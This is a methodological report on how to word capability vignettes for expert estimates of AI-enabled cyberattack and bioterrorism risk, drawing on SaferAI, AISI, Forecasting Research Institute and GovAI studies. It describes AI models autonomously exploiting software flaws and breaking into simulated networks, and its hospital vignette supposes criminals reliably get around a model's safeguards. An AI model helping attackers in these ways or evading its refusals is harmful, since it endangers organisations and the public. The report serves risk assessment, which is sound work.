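Even a threshold that describes actions can be hard to apply. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical cyber threshold. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached it. The evidence it described included benchmark results and expert tests in which Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. The threshold requires "many" hardened systems, so OpenAI had to judge whether the evidence was enough.

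OpenAI also explained the threshold in plainer words, as finding and exploiting flaws "without a person guiding each step". The formal wording is "without human intervention". A system that needed a person's help once or twice in an attack would meet the plainer wording but not the formal one, so using the plainer wording in a study would describe a lower level of capability.

A vignette could avoid these difficulties by asking experts to suppose that a company has declared a threshold reached. Anyone can check whether it has, but the declaration depends on the company as well as the system. OpenAI has, as a precaution, treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out. A declaration can therefore come before the capability, so AI specialists should give the two different probabilities.

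Anthropic reported a similar difficulty in February 2026 with its threshold for automated AI research. It concluded that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Conditions based on company thresholds can become outdated, for example when a model reaches the threshold. No model met OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold when the company published it in April 2025. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released a model that did, along with its *Safety overview* (2026), so "Suppose an AI system reaches the Critical threshold" now describes the present.

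Companies also change the text of their thresholds. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. In April it clarified its threshold on AI that doubles the rate of progress, which readers could have misread as doubling researchers' productivity, and in May it revised its threshold on new chemical and biological weapons. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* lists four versions of that company's framework since May 2024. In August 2026 OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would change its *Preparedness Framework*. A study that uses a company threshold should therefore print the full wording and its date, not just the name of the level.

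### What a usable description contains

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises companies to write threat scenarios that specify the attacker, the weaknesses and techniques involved, the stages of the attack and the estimated impact. A vignette needs a different list, because the impact is what the expert is there to estimate. It should cover eight things about the capability:

- **Task.** What the system starts with, and what counts as success.
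- **Success rate.** How often it succeeds, and on which set of cases.
- **Number of attempts.** How many tries that rate allows, and whether more would help.
- **Tools and human help.** What software or equipment it uses, and what the person using it must know and do.
- **Cost.** The money and time that each attempt takes.
- **Access and safeguards.** Who can get the system, and what it refuses to do for them.
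- **Typical failures.** Whether failures are harmless, expensive or likely to give the user away.
- **Missing abilities.** Related things that the system still cannot do.

A vignette has to state the number of attempts along with the success rate. The vignette that opened this report describes a system that breaks into companies in four attempts out of ten. If every attempt has an independent 40% chance, the chance of breaking into a given company within five attempts is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. But if the system always succeeds against 40 companies in every 100 and always fails against the rest, the chance is still 40% after five attempts. The vignette fits both cases, but criminals with time for five attempts at each company would break into more than twice as many companies in the first case.

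Cost matters because it limits how often criminals can try, and a success rate alone doesn't include it. If a set of attempts on one company costs $200 and succeeds 40% of the time, each success costs an average of $500. If the set costs $20,000 and succeeds just as often, each success costs an average of $50,000, and only a well-funded gang could use the system widely.

### A vague vignette rewritten

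The hospital question from the first section could have a vaguer condition: "By 2028, advanced AI significantly increases criminals' ability to break into the networks of ordinary organisations." The second column of this table, read from top to bottom, could replace that condition.

| Field | New wording | Ambiguity it removes | Assumption it brings in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Given only an organisation's name, an AI system takes full control of its office network. The organisation has 200 to 1,000 employees. | Whether "break into" means reading one person's email or controlling everything | Hospitals are about as hard to attack as other organisations of their size |
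| Success rate | It succeeds against 40 of every 100 such organisations picked at random. | How much "significantly" is | Criminals' targets resemble a random sample |
| Number of attempts | This allows five attempts at each one, and further attempts rarely help. | Whether patient criminals can do better than 40% | The other 60 have lasting strengths rather than good luck |
| Tools and human help | The user has no security training, supplies freely available software and does nothing else. | Whether the criminals' own skill matters | Experienced criminals would gain little by working alongside the system |
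| Cost | Five attempts cost about $200 and take a day. | Whether criminals can afford ten targets or ten thousand | There is enough computing capacity for mass use at this price |
| Access and safeguards | Anyone can buy access throughout 2028, and criminals have a dependable way around the safeguards. | Whether the system would refuse to help criminals | The seller does not close the gap all year |
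| Typical failures | When it fails, it usually sets off an alarm. | Whether criminals risk anything by trying | Somebody notices the alarm and responds |
| Missing abilities | Once it controls a network, it is no better than the AI systems of 2025 at the rest of an attack. | Whether it can also cause the disruption by itself | One ability can advance far ahead of closely related ones |

For the hospital question, the last row may matter most. Ambulances turn away only if somebody disrupts the hospital after the break-in, and under the new wording that disruption still takes skilled people. An expert who accepts this wording may conclude that the number of experienced gangs limits the harm, however easy break-ins become. An expert who read the original sentence could have imagined a system that carries out the whole attack. Leaving related abilities open, as Murray and colleagues did, would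 at least avoid describing a system that is implausibly good at one task and poor at related ones.

The rewriting also reveals assumptions that were hidden in the vague version. For instance, criminals don't pick targets at random, and if they can recognise the 40 vulnerable organisations in advance, almost all of their attacks will succeed. Another sentence could specify whether they can, but it would introduce assumptions of its own. It is reasonable to stop adding detail once the remaining interpretations would no longer change the expert's estimate much.

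### Narrow and broad conditions

The new vignette is easier to check than the original, but it describes far fewer futures. Exact figures make the problem worse, because no real system will succeed against exactly 40 organisations in 100. If the vignette uses ranges such as "30 to 50" and "less than $1,000" instead, the AI specialists can sensibly assign it a probability. In a series of levels, neighbouring ranges must meet without overlapping.

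A condition can also be too narrow to indicate much about harm. "The system scores 80% on a named test" is easy to check, but a security expert may have little idea what would follow from it. "The system can do the work of a skilled intruder" is much easier to connect to harm, but people could argue at length about whether it was true. OpenAI faces the same problem in applying its thresholds. Its tests can help rule out a capability, but good results do not establish that a model has reached a threshold, so it adds expert testing and what it calls "holistic judgment".

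Researchers can use a condition of each kind and connect them with a further estimate. AI specialists judge how likely the broad ability is if a system passes the narrow test, and domain experts judge the harm with and without the broad ability. The analyst then calculates

P(harm | test passed) = P(ability | test passed) × P(harm | ability) + P(no ability | test passed) × P(harm | no ability)

As an invented example, if the AI specialists give the system a 60% chance of having the ability, and the probability of harm is 2% with the ability and 0.5% without it, the overall probability of harm is 1.4%. If they trusted the test less and gave the ability only a 20% chance, the overall probability would be 0.8%. The calculation assumes that the test result would not change the experts' estimate of harm if they already knew whether the system had the ability.

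This shifts much of the inference from the domain experts to people who know how test results carry over to real use. In the malware pilot, separate questions would have turned the disagreement about how closely test tasks resemble real attacks into different estimates of P(ability | test passed). Later tests of AI systems on realistic networks could then help to settle that disagreement.

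## Vignettes in cybersecurity elicitations

SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management, has run two studies in which cybersecurity experts estimated harm from hypothetical AI systems. Both used the hardest-task format, with tasks from security benchmarks. The first was the small malware pilot mentioned earlier, and the second asked each expert for ten times as many estimates.

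### The malware pilot

In the scenario that Murray and colleagues used for the pilot, a cybercrime group sends targeted phishing emails to break into the systems of a large US company in the S&P 500 index. The group installs malware, gains administrator rights, and steals data or money or demands a ransom. The risk model has six parts: the number of such groups, the attempts each makes in a year, the probabilities of three successive steps, and the damage from a successful attack. The experts estimated only the second probability, that the group develops and deploys its malware once the phishing has worked. The researchers chose this step because writing malware is closely related to programming, for which benchmarks already existed.

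The researchers picked five of the 40 exercises in Cybench, which the fastest people had taken between 7 minutes and five and a half hours to solve. For each exercise, experts read a summary of the challenge, the skills it requires and its solution. They then estimated "the probability of success of the malicious actor in creating malware using the LLM" (a large language model, the technology behind AI chatbots), assuming "that this specific task is the hardest task that the LLM can solve". The researchers also gave them a baseline of 25% for success without AI, which came from professional forecasters in another study.

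The question asked about creating the malware, but the step in the risk model also includes deploying it. In their written reasons, some experts considered whether the malware would get past the company's defences. An expert who took "creating" literally would have ignored this and given a higher number.

Each exercise took 15 minutes: seven and a half to read and make a first estimate, five to discuss it in one of two groups, and two and a half to revise. Of the 20 experts invited, 11 accepted, but two of those couldn't attend and two more left after the first hour. Seven answered every question, but conversations after the workshop showed that two had misread the questions, and the researchers excluded their answers. Researchers running a survey without follow-up conversations would probably have kept those answers.

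The final estimates were as follows. Two of the experts answered only for the first two exercises.

| Fastest human time | Exercise | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | Analysing a malicious script | 28%, 29%, 28%, 28% | 25.5%, 30%, 25.5% |
| 42 minutes | Exploiting a flaw in a network program | 45%, 41%, 35%, 45% | 27%, 28%, 28% |
| 123 minutes | Getting around limits on a program's input | 40%, 32%, 45% | 30%, 30% |
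| 244 minutes | Escaping a restricted programming environment | 60%, 55%, 60% | 33%, 33% |
| 330 minutes | Getting past a web firewall | 70%, 70%, 75% | 38%, 38% |

Murray and colleagues conclude that the AI models of early 2025 would raise the chance of success from 25% to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve all of Cybench would raise it to 40–65%. The second range is misleading, because none of the experts' five final answers for the hardest exercise they saw falls inside it. The experts split into two camps, and the range describes the uncertainty around the average of their answers. They also never considered a model that solves all of Cybench. Four of the benchmark's exercises took people longer than the hardest one the experts saw, including one that took about 24 hours.

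If the rest of the risk model stayed the same, group A's average for the hardest exercise would multiply expected damage by 2.9, and group B's by 1.5.

### Why the two groups disagreed

The groups differed on how closely the exercises resemble real attacks, as the first section described, and on how much a capable model would help criminals. Group A reasoned that many gangs have limited technical skills and would therefore gain a lot. Group B thought few gangs would know how to use such a model effectively. Murray and colleagues suggest treating group B's figures as a lower bound on uplift, but agreement between two people is weak support for a bound.

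That agreement may also partly reflect how the experts were grouped. On the first exercise, before any discussion, six of the seven experts in the table gave estimates between 25% and 35%, and the groups overlapped. The seventh gave 75%, then lowered it to 30%. On the second exercise, every first estimate in group A was higher than every first estimate in group B. One member of group B later wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to think less about whether an exercise was hard and more about whether it resembled a real network. The two experts who remained in group B gave identical final answers to the last three questions. The experts may have disagreed from the start, or discussion may have led each group to a shared interpretation. The pilot can't distinguish these explanations, and the results might have been different if the seven experts had been grouped differently.

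The answers also show a weakness of the hardest-task format. Two of the three remaining experts in group A gave a lower estimate for a system whose limit is the 123-minute exercise than for one whose limit is the 42-minute exercise, although the first system should be able to do everything the second can and so should be at least as useful to criminals. One explained that the longer exercise was tedious rather than creative, and that solving it didn't show that a system could handle other, more useful tasks. This expert was judging the value of one skill rather than the level of ability that the exercise was meant to represent. Several participants also doubted the ordering, since an exercise can take people a long time because it is tedious or depends on an obscure piece of knowledge.

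Participants also asked how long the gang had to succeed and whether the AI system needed one attempt or several. Some reported feeling the pull, described earlier, to raise their estimates with each exercise. Two experts lowered their estimates on the third exercise, so the pull evidently didn't determine every answer. But estimates would also rise if experts sincerely believed that an AI system able to solve harder exercises is more dangerous, and the pilot cannot show how much of the increase came from each cause.

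### The larger ransomware study

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025) presents nine risk models, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of them, and AI models acting as experts did so for the other eight. In the human experts' scenario, a gang of about ten people with around $1 million breaks into a business with 75 to 250 employees, copies its data, encrypts the originals and demands a ransom.

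The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each expert made 50 estimates and gave a range and a written reason for every one. The experts worked alone over several weeks, with one online discussion between the two rounds, so they had far more time than the pilot's 15 minutes per exercise.

The vignettes also resolved one of the pilot's ambiguities by defining "solves" as succeeding more than 90% of the time. The researchers took the levels for some factors from Cybench and for others from BountyBench, a set of real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. BountyBench doesn't include how long humans took on its tasks, so the researchers had an AI model rank the tasks by difficulty, and a cybersecurity expert checked part of the ranking.

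Murray and colleagues found that the experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Disagreement about quantities also grew as the AI system became more capable. Part of the reason is that a step that already succeeds half the time can at most double its success rate, while the number of attacks can grow tenfold or more. Total risk is the product of all the factors, so those with no upper limit can account for most of the uncertainty.

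The experts also differed in how well their ranges reflected this disagreement. An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's has reason to be less certain, and should give a wider range. For each expert, the researchers calculated the correlation between the width of the ranges and the distance of the best guesses from the group's average. The correlations ran from 0.08, almost no relationship, to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. A low correlation suggests that an expert's ranges contain little information about which of their answers to trust. Even an expert with a high correlation could be inaccurate, because the whole group could be wrong.

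Two experts gave unusual answers. One gave a value about three times lower than the baseline, and the researchers suspect that this person ignored the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for one factor at all five levels, which is correct if something other than AI limits the factor. Some experts argued, for instance, that ransom payments depend on what the victim can afford. Others said that the main barrier to joining a ransomware operation isn't technical, and noted that one gang, LockBit, had required a deposit of one bitcoin from new partners.

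Ransom negotiation caused some of the sharpest disagreement. The vignettes described the hacking tasks a system could solve, and experts had to infer from these how persuasive it was. One argument was that a model can now become an excellent hacker without becoming a much better writer. Abilities used to improve together because AI models learned them all from the same huge body of text, but newer models get much more training on specific technical tasks. Experts who expected AI to affect negotiations said it could find more damaging material in the stolen data, or help criminals who don't speak the victim's language well. Others replied that company policy decides whether a victim pays, and that professional negotiators would outperform the AI.

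The first part of this dispute is about how AI abilities develop together, so knowledge of ransomware alone can't settle it. Under sequential conditioning, AI specialists would answer that question. A vignette that specified how well the system negotiates would have left the security experts to judge how victims respond to pressure, which they know about.

### Matching a real model to a level

To apply these estimates to a real AI model, an analyst has to decide which described level the model has reached. This is rarely simple, because few real models solve every task up to some point and none beyond it. Murray and colleagues illustrate their solution with the best BountyBench result they knew of at the time, from OpenAI's o3 model. They rank 47 tasks by difficulty, with 1 as the easiest.

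1. List the tasks that the model solved. Their ranks were 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41.
2. Add the ranks, which gives 113.
3. Count up from the easiest task, adding the ranks until the next one would take the total above 113. The first 14 ranks add up to 105, and the 15th would make it 120, so the model is at level 14.
4. Use the experts' estimates for the hardest task they saw that is no higher than this level.

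The level-14 vignette describes a system that solves the 14 easiest tasks and fails at the other 33. The real model had solved only two of those 14, plus three much harder tasks, so the vignette was wrong about 15 of the 47 tasks. A vignette describing a system that solves no tasks would have been wrong about only five.

The rule can also give very different models the same or similar levels. A model that solved only the three hardest tasks would score 138 and reach level 16, just above a model that solved the 14 easiest. Most security experts would presumably find the first model far more alarming. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure is imperfect and that the real model can't solve some tasks below its assigned level.

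The last step introduces more error, because the human experts had seen only five BountyBench tasks. The researchers assigned the model to a task involving a program called LibreChat. That task ranks 13th in their worked example but 16th, above the model's level, in their list of the tasks shown to experts. If that list is right, the rule should have selected the next task down, which ranks third.

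The vignette and the matching also used different standards for success. Experts imagined a system that solves a task more than nine times in ten, but the published results counted a task as solved if o3 succeeded in any of three attempts. A model with a 30% chance per attempt would pass that test about 66% of the time, so passing it is weak evidence of the reliability the experts assumed.

For Cybench, the researchers tried three ways of estimating the limit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model solved about 99% of easy exercises (those that took humans under 21 minutes), 50% of medium ones (21 to 90 minutes), and 14% of longer ones. Using the overall score or counting half of the medium exercises put its limit at a 45-minute exercise, while counting only the easy ones put it at an 11-minute exercise. All three methods led to the same 11-minute vignette for the human experts' estimates,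 but only because the experts had seen nothing between that exercise and one ranked 24th out of 42. A deeper problem is that a system that solves medium exercises half the time fits none of the vignettes, because it neither solves them reliably nor mostly fails.

A vignette could give those three success rates instead of a single limit. Experts would have more to keep in mind, but AI specialists could check the description against a real model without forcing the model onto a scale.

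### Where the tests stand in late 2026

Current AI models have reached or passed every Cybench level in both studies. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, solved every exercise it attempted on the first try, according to *Section 3*, a summary of the company's report on the model. Technical constraints limited it to 35 of the 40 exercises. The website AI World notes that Anthropic had already declared Cybench no longer useful for tracking progress in its February report on Claude Opus 4.6, about two months after the larger study came out. Murray and colleagues had deliberately chosen benchmarks on which the best models still scored well below the maximum.

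No vignette in either study describes a model like Mythos Preview. The pilot's highest level describes a system that can't solve anything harder than a 330-minute exercise, but Mythos Preview solved everything it attempted. The experts' estimates for that level therefore don't cover Mythos Preview, although an analyst could use them as a rough minimum.

It is harder to tell which BountyBench levels models have passed. The larger study includes scores up to October 2025, when the best its researchers knew of was o3's 12.5%, and they warned that the public results were already out of date. OpenAI's Astra has since found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system (see the previous section), so models have probably already passed the lower levels. But under the matching rule, we can't determine a model's level without a list of the tasks it has solved.

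The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on whole simulated networks, which address group B's objection that exercises are isolated puzzles. *How good is Mythos?* (pointestimate) explains that a model has to link many steps across several machines. Mythos Preview was the first to complete all 32 steps of The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small and weakly defended company. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May a newer version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second network, Cooling Tower, in three of ten.

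The institute then built harder networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the hardest, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both models in the title broke into it without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

These results count against both of group B's arguments. The models handled a long chain of connected problems, and nobody with a rare talent for using AI had to guide them. However, Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that no security team was watching the network, that the model's safeguards were off, and that a setup error gave it a head start. The pilot asked about some of the largest companies in the United States, which do have security teams, so these results don't answer the participants' question about the strength of the defences.

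Whether a model "solves" a network also depends on the definition. The May version of Mythos Preview had solved both networks in the ordinary sense, but it had not met the larger study's standard of succeeding more than nine times in ten on either. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded against Zero Energy in all 12 attempts, but that isn't enough to show that it meets the standard, because a system with a success rate of exactly 90% would succeed 12 times in a row about 28% of the time. It would take 29 straight successes to rule out a rate of 90% or lower with 95% confidence. All 12 attempts were also against the same network, so they can't show what share of real companies would be vulnerable, which the hospital vignette specifies.

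Researchers can use the speed of progress to estimate how soon a set of levels will be out of date. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete was doubling every 8 months according to its November 2025 estimate, and every 4.7 months according to its February 2026 estimate. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. In December 2024, leading models were reliable on Cybench exercises of up to about 32 minutes. The pilot's 330-minute exercise is about 3.4 doublings longer, which would take 27 months at the slower rate and 16 months at the faster one. Mythos Preview arrived 16 months after December 2024. The comparison is rough because AISI measures progress on its own set of tasks, but it suggests that a study with levels like the pilot's would be out of date in a year or two.

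AI specialists also need to know which system a result belongs to. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* attributes part of the disagreement over Mythos Preview to there being two versions, an earlier one about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5 and a later one that was much stronger. The models also scored close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks in the comparison, so those benchmarks could barely separate them.

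### Estimating costs instead of probabilities

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez et al., 2025) measures how much AI saves an attacker rather than how much it raises the chance of success. According to Murray and colleagues' summary, Rodriguez and colleagues start with typical attacks, drawing on more than 12,000 real incidents involving AI. Experts then identify the bottlenecks, which are the steps that use at least 10% of an attack's total resources. Finally, the researchers measure how much AI reduces the resources needed for those steps.

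Suppose an attack costs a gang $100,000, including $40,000 to find a way into the network (these figures are invented). If AI halves the cost of that step, the whole attack costs $80,000, and a gang with $1 million can afford 12 attacks instead of 10, even if each attack is no more likely to succeed.

This approach relies less on the experts' imagination. They estimate what attacks cost, which they know from experience, and tests of AI systems measure the savings. The security expert needs no vignette and has no inference gap to bridge, although somebody must still decide whether savings in a test would carry over to a real attack. Nobody can test a system that doesn't exist yet, so for future systems an analyst would have to ask experts to imagine the savings, and would need vignettes again.

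Each method can miss a step that matters. A step that costs very little but usually fails would not count as a bottleneck under the 10% rule, yet an AI system that made it reliable could greatly increase the number of successful attacks. In the larger SaferAI study, the researchers saved the experts' time by not asking about steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time, since AI could raise their success rates by a factor of at most 1.18. But such a step might take a gang two months, and any time saved would appear only in the experts' estimates of how many attacks the gang attempts, where it could not be separated from everything else that affects that number.

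Murray and colleagues prefer estimating probabilities to estimating costs because probabilities are clearly defined in every field, whereas a cost combines money, time and knowledge, which an analyst must convert into a common unit. They accept that costs may give a simpler measure of uplift and regard the two methods as complementary.

A list of bottlenecks, like a vignette, can go out of date. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run against Zero Energy used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9. If the cost of the example's $40,000 step fell to $50, the whole attack would cost $60,050. A step that still cost $6,500, such as negotiating the ransom, would then rise from 6.5% to 10.8% of the total and become a bottleneck.

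## Vignettes in biosecurity elicitations

Two studies from 2025 used vignettes to estimate the risk that people will cause an epidemic with the help of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 68 people for the overall probability of such an epidemic. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the non-profit GovAI, broke the risk into six quantities and asked 11 reviewers to estimate them. The vignettes in these studies describe AI's capabilities through a comparison with virologists, the result of a trial or the verdict of a panel of judges. Neither study used the hardest-task format.

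### The Forecasting Research Institute survey

The institute recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, chosen for their strong results in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Of the experts, 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate. Participants estimated the risk that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They gave one unconditional estimate and others conditional on thirteen scenarios about AI capabilities in tests in early 2026. The experts' main results were as follows.

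| What the experts supposed | Median annual risk |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the unconditional forecast) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and DNA synthesis | 0.4% |

Several other capabilities also led to a median of about 1.5%, and the superforecasters' answers were similar to the experts'.

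Besides DNA-synthesis screening, the safeguards required AI companies to keep the weights of their leading models private, so that outsiders couldn't run unrestricted copies, and to defend against jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions. The capability had raised the median estimate by 0.95 percentage points, and these measures lowered it by 0.85. The Forecasting Research Institute says this brought the risk back close to baseline.

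That comparison makes the safeguards look more effective than they are, because the baseline is a forecast for a world that may not have them. Screening would also stop some attackers who don't use AI. Suppose the safeguards alone would cut the unconditional risk from 0.3% to 0.15% (an invented figure). The capability would then still make an epidemic 2.7 times as likely in a world with safeguards. Measuring the remaining uplift requires an estimate of the risk with the safeguards but without the capability.

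The last row of the table could also confuse a careful reader, because it assumes both that AI has enabled half of non-experts to do something and that safeguards stop non-experts from using AI to do it. The two assumptions are consistent if the capability is what people achieve in a trial with an unrestricted model, and the safeguards apply to the models that the public can use.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

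The troubleshooting test in the survey was the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), 57 virologists helped develop its 322 multiple-choice questions. The questions are about practical laboratory problems, many of which the virologists had met in their own experiments, and are meant to be hard to answer with a web search.

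*AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that experts with internet access scored an average of 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts when tested on the same questions. These results did not show that the survey's condition had been met, because the experts worked alone and the condition referred to a team. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore ran a further study with SecureBio to measure how well top virologists do, and found that o3 matched them.

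The model o3 met the condition "matches a top team of virologists" even though it got more than half of the test's questions wrong. An expert who knew only the condition could easily have imagined a model that is almost always right. Giving the team's score in the vignette would have prevented this.

o3 reached this result by April 2025, although most participants had expected it only after 2030. AI had probably also met another of the survey's conditions, strong performance on long-form questions about biological threats. Most experts expected the survey's capabilities to arrive between 2030 and 2040, so many may have pictured the sort of system they expected in the 2030s. Their 1.5% estimate would then apply to a more capable system than o3.

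AI Frontiers' commentary argues that public access to AI virologists raises biological risk "by orders of magnitude", because hundreds of millions of people could gain skills that only a few hundred top virologists have had. The survey's experts expected a similar test result to increase risk fivefold. The commentary's estimate holds only if an AI that scores well on the test gives its users a virologist's skills, and if those new users are about as likely as virologists to attempt an attack.

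Models have kept improving on the test. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 54% without the software that lets it work as an agent. SecureBio has also reported that another pre-release model beat every other model it had tested. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* examines three biology benchmarks, and this was the only one that models had not largely saturated. A score of 54% still leaves room for improvement.

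The test can therefore still separate stronger models from weaker ones. But o3 and GPT-5.6 Sol both meet the survey's condition, as would a model with full marks, so the condition doesn't distinguish between them. A new study could instead use score ranges, such as 40–55% and 55–70%, and give the human team's score for comparison.

It would also have to specify how to count refusals. On two of its other biology tests, SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions but did very well on the rest. Suppose a model would get 60% of the questions right if it answered them all, but it refuses half of them at random. It scores 30% if refusals count as wrong answers and 60% if the testers leave them out. If the virologists' team scored 40%, the model would meet the condition only if refusals were left out. The higher score is more relevant to attackers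 who can get around the refusals, and the lower one to those who can't.

### Why a stronger condition drew no higher estimate

Enabling half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus seems a far greater achievement than doing well on a test, yet the median risk estimate for it was slightly lower. This is hard to justify if an AI system that could help non-experts that much would almost certainly do well on the test. The risk given the test result would then be an average over futures in which AI can also get non-experts through the laboratory work and futures in which it can't. If the first kind made up 30% of the total and had a risk of 1.25%, the second kind would need a risk of about 1.6% to bring the average to 1.5%, which would mean that AI was more dangerous when it couldn't help non-experts.

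However, the gap between the medians is small enough to depend on one expert's answer. The median of 46 answers is halfway between the 23rd and 24th when ranked. A median of 1.25% may mean that these were 1% and 1.5%, in which case the medians would have been equal if one more expert had answered 1.5% instead of 1%. But chance in who took part cannot fully explain the gap. If the same experts answered both questions, at least one must have given a lower estimate for the influenza condition for its median to be lower.

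The wording may have given them good reasons. Righetti, who drew on the same survey, defines a very similar condition in detail, although the institute's version may differ. It describes a randomised trial with these features:

- The 100 participants have undergraduate degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics.
- One group uses the best AI systems of early 2026, including versions that don't refuse dangerous requests. The other has the internet and AI systems roughly as good as the best of 2023.
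- Participants have three months, a budget of $100,000 and a financial reward for success.
- The AI has several advantages over 2023 models but has not made extreme progress in improving itself. For example, it can't replace a top machine-learning engineer.
- The trial is of a high standard, and another group has replicated it.

The "non-experts" in this version are science graduates with a generous budget, so its claim is much weaker than the summary suggests. Criminals may also be unable to get the unrestricted model. The limit on self-improvement discourages experts from raising their estimates just because the result suggests rapid progress in every field. A bare statement that AI has matched top virologists includes no such limit.

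The two conditions also involve different kinds of help. The trial concerns one type of virus, and people may already have some immunity to a known strain. Troubleshooting skill could help with many viruses, and it could help people who already have laboratory training. An expert who worries mainly about trained attackers could therefore reasonably find the test result more alarming than the trial result.

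Later results suggest that the influenza figure was not a fluke. In a follow-up survey, Parry and colleagues asked a different group to suppose that half of the novices with AI had completed the core tasks in a repeat of Active Site's laboratory trial. The median risk estimate was 1.3%, close to the first survey's 1.25%, although the tasks were easier and the outcome included outbreaks that caused $1 trillion of damage. But when Righetti compared his own estimates with the first survey, he found a figure of about 2% for the condition he considered closest to his trial scenario.

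These estimates are too close together, and their conditions too different, to show which capability experts consider worse. They do suggest that experts expect each capability to multiply the risk by roughly four to seven. Researchers who want a ranking could ask each expert which condition is more dangerous and why, and then ask for an estimate with both conditions true.

### Three capabilities in a six-part model

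Righetti considers only epidemics that lone attackers cause deliberately. "Lone" includes groups of up to five people acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. An epidemic counts only if it kills more than 10,000 people within three years. The report has a vignette for each of three barriers that currently make such attacks difficult.

| Vignette | What has to happen | Barrier it lowers |
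|---|---|---|
| AI Lab Coach | In a randomised trial, AI raises the share of science graduates who can synthesise an influenza virus by 10 percentage points | Laboratory skill |
| AI Ops Coach | In a randomised trial, AI enables science graduates to write an attack plan that a panel of judges gives an average of 7 out of 9 | Planning and avoiding detection |
| Virus Discovery | Most members of a panel judge that an expert team's design would probably cause an outbreak comparable to COVID-19 | Finding a virus that would spread |

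The US national security community would appoint both panels. For comparison, teams using only the internet scored 3.5 out of 9 in an earlier study of attack planning.

Righetti deliberately leaves open how AI would achieve these results. A laboratory coach might give written instructions or watch through an augmented-reality headset, and either would count if it produced the required result. Observers therefore don't have to agree on what makes a system a coach.

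The evidence the condition requires can still be weak. With 50 people in each group, a rise of 10 percentage points might mean one success without AI and six with it. A difference that large would arise by chance about 11% of the time, so it would not be statistically significant. The instruction to assume a successful replication is therefore important.

The wording of Virus Discovery is also inconsistent. It describes a virus that is likely to cause an outbreak comparable to COVID-19, but its example is a virus with a chance above 33% of having an R0 greater than 1. R0 is the average number of people each infected person infects when nobody is immune. Few people would call a 34% chance "likely", and a virus with an R0 of 1.1 would meet the numerical test but spread far more slowly than COVID-19 did.

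Righetti then estimates the expected deaths per year by multiplying six quantities:

A × L × O × R × E × D

- **A** is the number of people with the relevant education and enough money.
- **L** is the share of them who could synthesise a virus in a laboratory.
- **O** is the share of those who could also overcome the practical obstacles outside it.
- **R** is the share who would try in a given year.
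- **E** is the probability that an attack becomes an epidemic.
- **D** is the number of deaths if it does.

The first four factors have separate values for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with bachelor's degrees in science and related subjects, and everyone else. Multiplying all the factors except the last gives the annual probability of an epidemic. Righetti puts this at 0.15% at present (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%) and 1.0% if AI reaches both the Lab Coach and Ops Coach levels (90% range 0.15% to 13%).

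The Lab Coach trial shows only that more science graduates succeed in the laboratory. Righetti makes several further changes to the model, and multiplying his central values shows how much each adds. The totals from this multiplication differ slightly from the published totals, which come from simulations.

| Changes, added one after another | Annual probability of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| None | 0.16% |
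| Graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11%, as in the trial | 0.47% |
| Success also rises from 20% to 40% among people with doctorates, and from 0.1% to 1% among everyone else | 0.69% |
| People without doctorates become twice as likely to try | 1.14% |

Only about a third of the increase comes directly from the trial result. The rest comes from judgments about what else would be true if AI were that good. These judgments are reasonable, since AI that helps science graduates would probably help other people too, and some people might be more willing to try if they expected to succeed. But these judgments could lead two experts who accepted the same trial result to give estimates that differ by more than a factor of two.

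(Anyone repeating this calculation should know that Righetti's summary table labels the O values as the share of people who would be "caught or stopped". The published totals come out right only if they are the share who succeed.)

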